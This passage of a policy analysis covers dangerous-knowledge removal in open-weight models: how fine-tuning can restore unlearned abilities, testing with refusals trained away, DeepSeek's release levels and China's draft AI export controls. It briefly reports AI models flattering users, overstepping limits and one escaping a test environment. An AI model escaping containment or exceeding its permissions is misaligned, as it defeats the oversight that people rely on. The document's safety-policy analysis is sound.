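Higher usage limits can have a similar effect. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker trying to avoid detection on a live system could hardly make that many attempts, but one searching public source code for flaws could.

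### A retest that would detect the return

Lee, Foote and colleagues' experiment shows why a developer should do more than repeat the original test after retraining a model. Suppose a regulator approves a model that scores 32% on a test of dangerous biology, and 43% after a fixed amount of further training. An update then brings the knowledge back, and the developer applies unlearning until the score is 32% again. The original test would show no difference. But if the same further training now raised the score to 78%, the regulator would know that the developer had only hidden the knowledge.

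The retest should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and give it the search tools, documents and number of attempts that real users will have. If the developer has a change plan like those the FDA approves for medical devices, the plan's limit should apply to the model's score after further training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues needed 17 hours for each attack, which suggests that such a retest need not be very expensive for a small model. It would cost far more for a frontier model.

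### What removal costs legitimate users

Dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, so a developer who removes dangerous knowledge usually loses some useful knowledge too. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of the dangerous documents only at a setting where 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Rathi and Radford meant to remove only medical knowledge, but their filtered models did slightly worse in biology.

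In Jin and colleagues' experiments, removing knowledge about biological threats lowered Qwen's score on a broad test of academic subjects from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decline, so biologists and doctors would lose the most. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma cut its score on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, a loss with no obvious safety benefit, although later fine-tuning repaired most of the damage.

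Filtering seems to suit biology better than hacking. Someone designing a biological weapon needs particular facts that appear in fairly few documents. A hacker also needs general programming skill and persistence over long tasks, which developers want their models to have. Jin and colleagues lowered their models' scores on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, and the effect lasted well through fine-tuning, but a lower score on such questions does not establish that a model has become worse at breaking into computers. The same doubt applies to Chinese open-weight models released with reduced cyber abilities.

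Filtering is also a poor way to change a model's habits. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text sometimes resisted attacks less well than ordinary ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies that require no specialized knowledge, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. If so, filtering by subject matter would not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery or the overstepping that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

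### Which restrictions survive without control of the weights

Classifiers, refusal training and ordinary unlearning all depend on someone trustworthy keeping control of the weights. A regulator could accept any of them for a hosted model, provided the host keeps testing it. None of them would justify publishing the weights of a model that would be dangerous without them.

Filtering the training data, and perhaps distilling a model after unlearning or building it with removable parts, could still offer some protection after a developer has lost control of the weights, because these methods make a dangerous version slower and more expensive to produce. A regulator should ask for the results of retraining tests before the developer publishes the weights. Filtering is useful for closed models too, because a thief would get a less dangerous model.

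The most durable methods are also the hardest to correct. A host can loosen an overcautious classifier in a day, but a developer who has filtered too much biology out of the training data may have to retrain the model. Developers must also decide what to filter before training begins, so a regulator that discovers a danger in a finished model must choose among a classifier, unlearning, removable experts and withdrawal, or wait for a replacement.

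A host can reduce this trade-off by controlling what the model reads. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that the host could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted scientist is using it. The host could then widen or narrow access without retraining the model, and someone who stole the weights would not get the database.

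## DeepSeek's release policy and China's draft export ban

A company can change the restrictions on a model it hosts at any time, but it has to settle them before release if it publishes the weights. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, set out when it would withhold a future model's weights. In October, China's Commerce Ministry had proposed export controls on advanced AI, including a ban on some hacking technology.

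### Why the decision comes before release

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate widely.

A developer can repair a hosted model or switch it off, but gives up that control by publishing the weights. It may also give up legal control. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter the model and use it commercially. Inc. Russia notes that cloud companies could therefore offer R1 independently of DeepSeek.

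A developer cannot take back model weights once it has published them, but if it withholds them by mistake, it can still publish them a month later. A well-founded suspicion should therefore be enough evidence to delay publication, even if it would not justify shutting down a service that customers depend on.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy covers four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. In each area, the company compares a new model with its rivals and assigns it a level. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that a model could trail the leaders in general rankings and still have a worrying ability in one area.

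The table follows the conditions in IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. A "red line" is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may offer it online and publish the weights |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and explicit approval; before publishing the weights, DeepSeek must also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release |
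| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis; DeepSeek may publish the weights only if it can show a sufficient safety margin and documents it internally |

The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek applies its safeguards. If the company cannot show a sufficient margin, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities, according to Inc. Russia. Because DeepSeek assesses hosted access separately, it can still offer the original model through its website or API, where correction would continue as usual.

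DeepSeek switches off its online service's filters before testing a model it may publish. This is much better than testing only the public chatbot, but a thorough test would also include training away the model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### Thresholds that move with the competition

All three levels depend on what other companies have built. Suppose DeepSeek's new model solves 60 of 100 hacking problems, the best closed model solves 58 and the best open-weight model solves 45. DeepSeek's model is at L3. A year later, a closed model solves 80, and DeepSeek's model drops to L2. Another company then releases an open-weight model that solves 65, so DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and DeepSeek may publish the weights, even though the model's abilities haven't changed.

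There is a reasonable argument for relative thresholds. Once attackers can download a stronger model, keeping a weaker one private protects few people. But small risks from successive releases can add up, as OpenAI's researchers warned. Relative thresholds also let one careless company lower the standard for everyone else. If it publishes a model that can help build a biological weapon, every slightly weaker model falls into L1, whose published conditions do not include a red-line analysis.

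DeepSeek may also find it hard to tell where the frontier is in cybersecurity, because Anthropic and OpenAI give only vetted users access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. If DeepSeek compared its models with the versions anyone can buy, which refuse much of this work, it would reach L3 sooner than if it used the companies' published results for the unrestricted models. A fixed limit on what a model can do would avoid both problems. DeepSeek could still consider rival models when judging how much a release would add to the danger.

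### Who checks DeepSeek's assessment

DeepSeek has set up an ethics committee of at least seven people to oversee and enforce the policy. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that the members may include outside experts and that the company will review the policy at least once a year. At L2, release requires the committee's approval. As at OpenAI, no outside body has to agree.

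Much depends on the committee's judgement. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement in frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion. The company also decides how wide a margin is sufficient and need only document it internally, so outsiders may never learn why it considered a model safe enough to publish. OpenAI, by contrast, published many of its test results for Astra.

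DeepSeek has a poor record of disclosing its safety tests. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported in September 2025 that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the company had tested its models internally for such risks. DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, and Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation. Other Chinese developers have also published little. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

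The policy is also new and easy to change. In July DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that openness was an unshakeable principle, even for the most powerful models, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*. Five months later the company reserved the right to make exceptions. It has not named any model it will hold back, and it insists that openness is not a risk in itself. The policy will be tested when DeepSeek has a model at L3 and has to weigh its red lines against the popularity that open releases have brought it.

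### The Commerce Ministry's draft

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the proposed export bans. One covers AI that generates malicious code, disguises it from detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Others cover models trained on China's "core data" and high-performance agents for highly sensitive settings. Exporters would need a licence for AI that helps both defenders and attackers find software vulnerabilities.

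They would also need one for the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture. A model would qualify in any of three ways:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least two trillion parameters, which are roughly the numbers that make up its weights
- it is among the global top ten on a measure such as performance, safety, training efficiency or volume of use

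The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* says some of these tests apply to models trained on "important data", but Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the training data as a separate ground for control. The size test would have the most immediate effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October.

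A model that needed a licence could still reach foreigners in several ways. This table is based on the ministry's explanation, as reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| How the technology reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website, or as a lightweight version on the user's device | No export licence |
| Through new open-source publication | Automatic licence, usually granted on application |
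| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Through other local deployment abroad | Ordinary export licence |
| Already public | Outside the controls |

The draft is therefore not a ban on open-weight models. It would be most restrictive for models in the malicious-code category, because that category is banned and the ministry offers licences only for restricted technologies. A developer could presumably avoid the ban by removing a model's ability to write malicious code before publishing it. The draft treats hosted models in nearly the opposite way to the American order against Fable 5, which required a licence for remote use by foreigners.

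The consultation ended on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still described the changes as a proposal. One part, in force since 16 October, requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This has evidently not stopped Chinese companies from publishing models. The state-media account Yuyuan Tantian wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

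The exclusion for public technology could encourage developers to publish sooner. ChinaTalk points out that they have a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final. This is the wrong incentive for a dangerous model, because the company would avoid a licensing requirement that could later be reversed by publishing the model, which can't be undone.

### Security and China's commercial interests

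The ministry says it aims to keep AI safe and under human control. It warns that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against sensitive systems. Chinese experts had such worries before the draft. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a non-binding framework that an influential Chinese standards body released in September 2025. The framework responded to the spread of open-source models and covered the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons.

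Safety explains the ban on malicious code better than it explains the licences for large models, because a model can rank in the top ten for training efficiency or popularity without being dangerous. ChinaTalk sees these controls mainly as protecting intellectual property, but notes that President Xi Jinping regards such protection as part of national security. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees the draft as a response to Western countries' own demands for sovereignty over key technologies, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

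The exemption for hosted access fits a commercial motive, since a Chinese company can sell access to its model abroad without handing over the weights. It can also be good safety policy, because the host keeps control of the model. Automatic licences for open-source releases are harder to explain on commercial or safety grounds, because publication gives the weights to competitors and criminals. The ministry seems to be trying to keep the benefits of openness while gaining some control over it. *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press) finds both aims in a speech by Xi, who called for open source and for "security and controllability".

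### Four releases: Qwen, Hy4, Kimi and GLM

In November Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that China's leading developers were releasing models with less ability to attack computers. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it early that month, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, so users could not download the full version. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights in August.

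The government's draft cannot explain all four decisions, although Ding and Anderson link the reductions to it. Z.AI acted two months before the draft appeared. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) dates Kimi K3.1 Pro to October, so Moonshot may also have begun its changes before the announcement. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave a safety reason, saying that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do harm. Alibaba may have had a commercial reason, because customers who cannot download its best model have to use a hosted service.

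Alibaba's choice leaves the company the most control and is the easiest to reverse, because it can still publish the weights later. The changes to Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro will protect people only as long as nobody restores the removed abilities, and experiments with other models suggest that the difficulty of restoring them depends heavily on how the developers removed them. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, called removing offensive material from the training data a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness.

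Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba also improved their models' defensive abilities, such as finding flaws in software. Attackers can use this ability too, because they need to find a flaw before they can exploit it. The reductions may therefore slow an attack while leaving the models able to do the part that used to require an expert.

Z.AI instead had the likely targets repaired before anyone could download the model. Fixing a flaw protects a company against every attacker who would have used it, including those with other models. But the developer has to find the flaws first, and can warn only the organisations it knows are affected. Someone who later fine-tunes GLM-5.3 may find many more flaws.

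### What open weights offer

Open weights let people study a model without asking its developer. Researchers could add removable experts to a Qwen model only because they had its weights. Outsiders can also check a developer's safety claims, which is especially useful when the developer publishes few tests. DeepSeek gives research, innovation and transparency as reasons to continue publishing weights.

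*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists control over data and operating costs among the practical advantages of open-weight models for businesses. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Network defenders also gain some independence, because neither a government nor a developer can switch off a copy on a defender's own machine the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

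Open models also give the leading American companies cheaper competitors. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, argue that the global adoption of Chinese models may change which countries depend on whom for technology. Open models spread control over existing models much more than control over future ones, because users who build products on DeepSeek's weights still depend on DeepSeek, or another company with a great deal of computing power, to train the next model. Meinhardt and Nong also warn that the Chinese government may not continue its support.

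### Misuse and the case for staged release

Hackers already use these models. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. This is strong evidence of misuse, but it does not show how much the model added to the attackers' skill or whether they could have used another one. Kimi K3 escaped a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites. Closed American models behaved worse in the summer's incidents, so keeping weights private does not prevent a model from attacking somebody on its own, but it does let the developer stop every copy it runs.

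Staged release could preserve much of the benefit of openness. A developer would first offer the model on its own servers, then give security teams and outside researchers fuller access, and publish the weights only after dealing with any problems they found. During the hosted stage, the developer would see real attempts at misuse that its tests had missed. It could cancel publication without taking the service away from ordinary users.

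The delay would help most with cyberattacks, because defenders can use the time to patch software. It would help less with biological weapons, since a few months is rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine, even for a known pathogen. A model that seriously helps with those weapons may have to stay closed indefinitely. Staging would also fail if the developer published the weights on schedule regardless of what the tests found.

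How much time a developer can gain depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In December 2025, DeepSeek rated V3.2 slightly behind the best American models, and The Straits Times reported that Chinese start-ups had made significant progress in closing the gap in the summer of 2026. Training computation suggests a sizeable gap remains. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2×10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the draft's limit. But it warns that this measure underrates models that activate only part of their network for each task, a design many Chinese developers use.

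If open models are only slightly behind the best closed ones, an attacker who is refused access to one model will soon be able to get an equivalent. This weakens the case for withholding a model permanently when rivals are about to publish something similar. A short delay is easier to justify, because defenders with early access to the best closed models have only a limited time to find and fix flaws before attackers get comparable tools.

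### What remains possible after publication

After publishing a model, a developer can still release a safer version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but neither step does much to stop someone determined to misuse the model. Cloud providers have more power over very large models. At one byte per parameter, a two-trillion-parameter model occupies two terabytes of memory, so most people would have to rent computers to run it. A provider could add a classifier, close suspicious accounts or refuse to host the model. The Straits Times notes that Z.AI already offers its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's. But other providers might be less careful, and an attacker could distil the large model into one that runs on much cheaper hardware.

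Governments can warn potential victims. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese AI system within 72 hours of its release, and that the federal cybersecurity agency issue alerts and advisories. Three days is enough to test a model on known hacking problems, but probably not to learn what a skilled team could make it do with further training. The department could publish a preliminary warning and update it as testers learned more.

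A warning is most useful when it specifies what to repair. If testers find that a published model can exploit a particular flaw in hospital software, the manufacturer can patch it without controlling any copy of the model. Hospitals still have to install the patch, and an attacker may reach the slower ones first. Early warnings like Z.AI's give hospitals more time than an assessment that begins after the weights are public.
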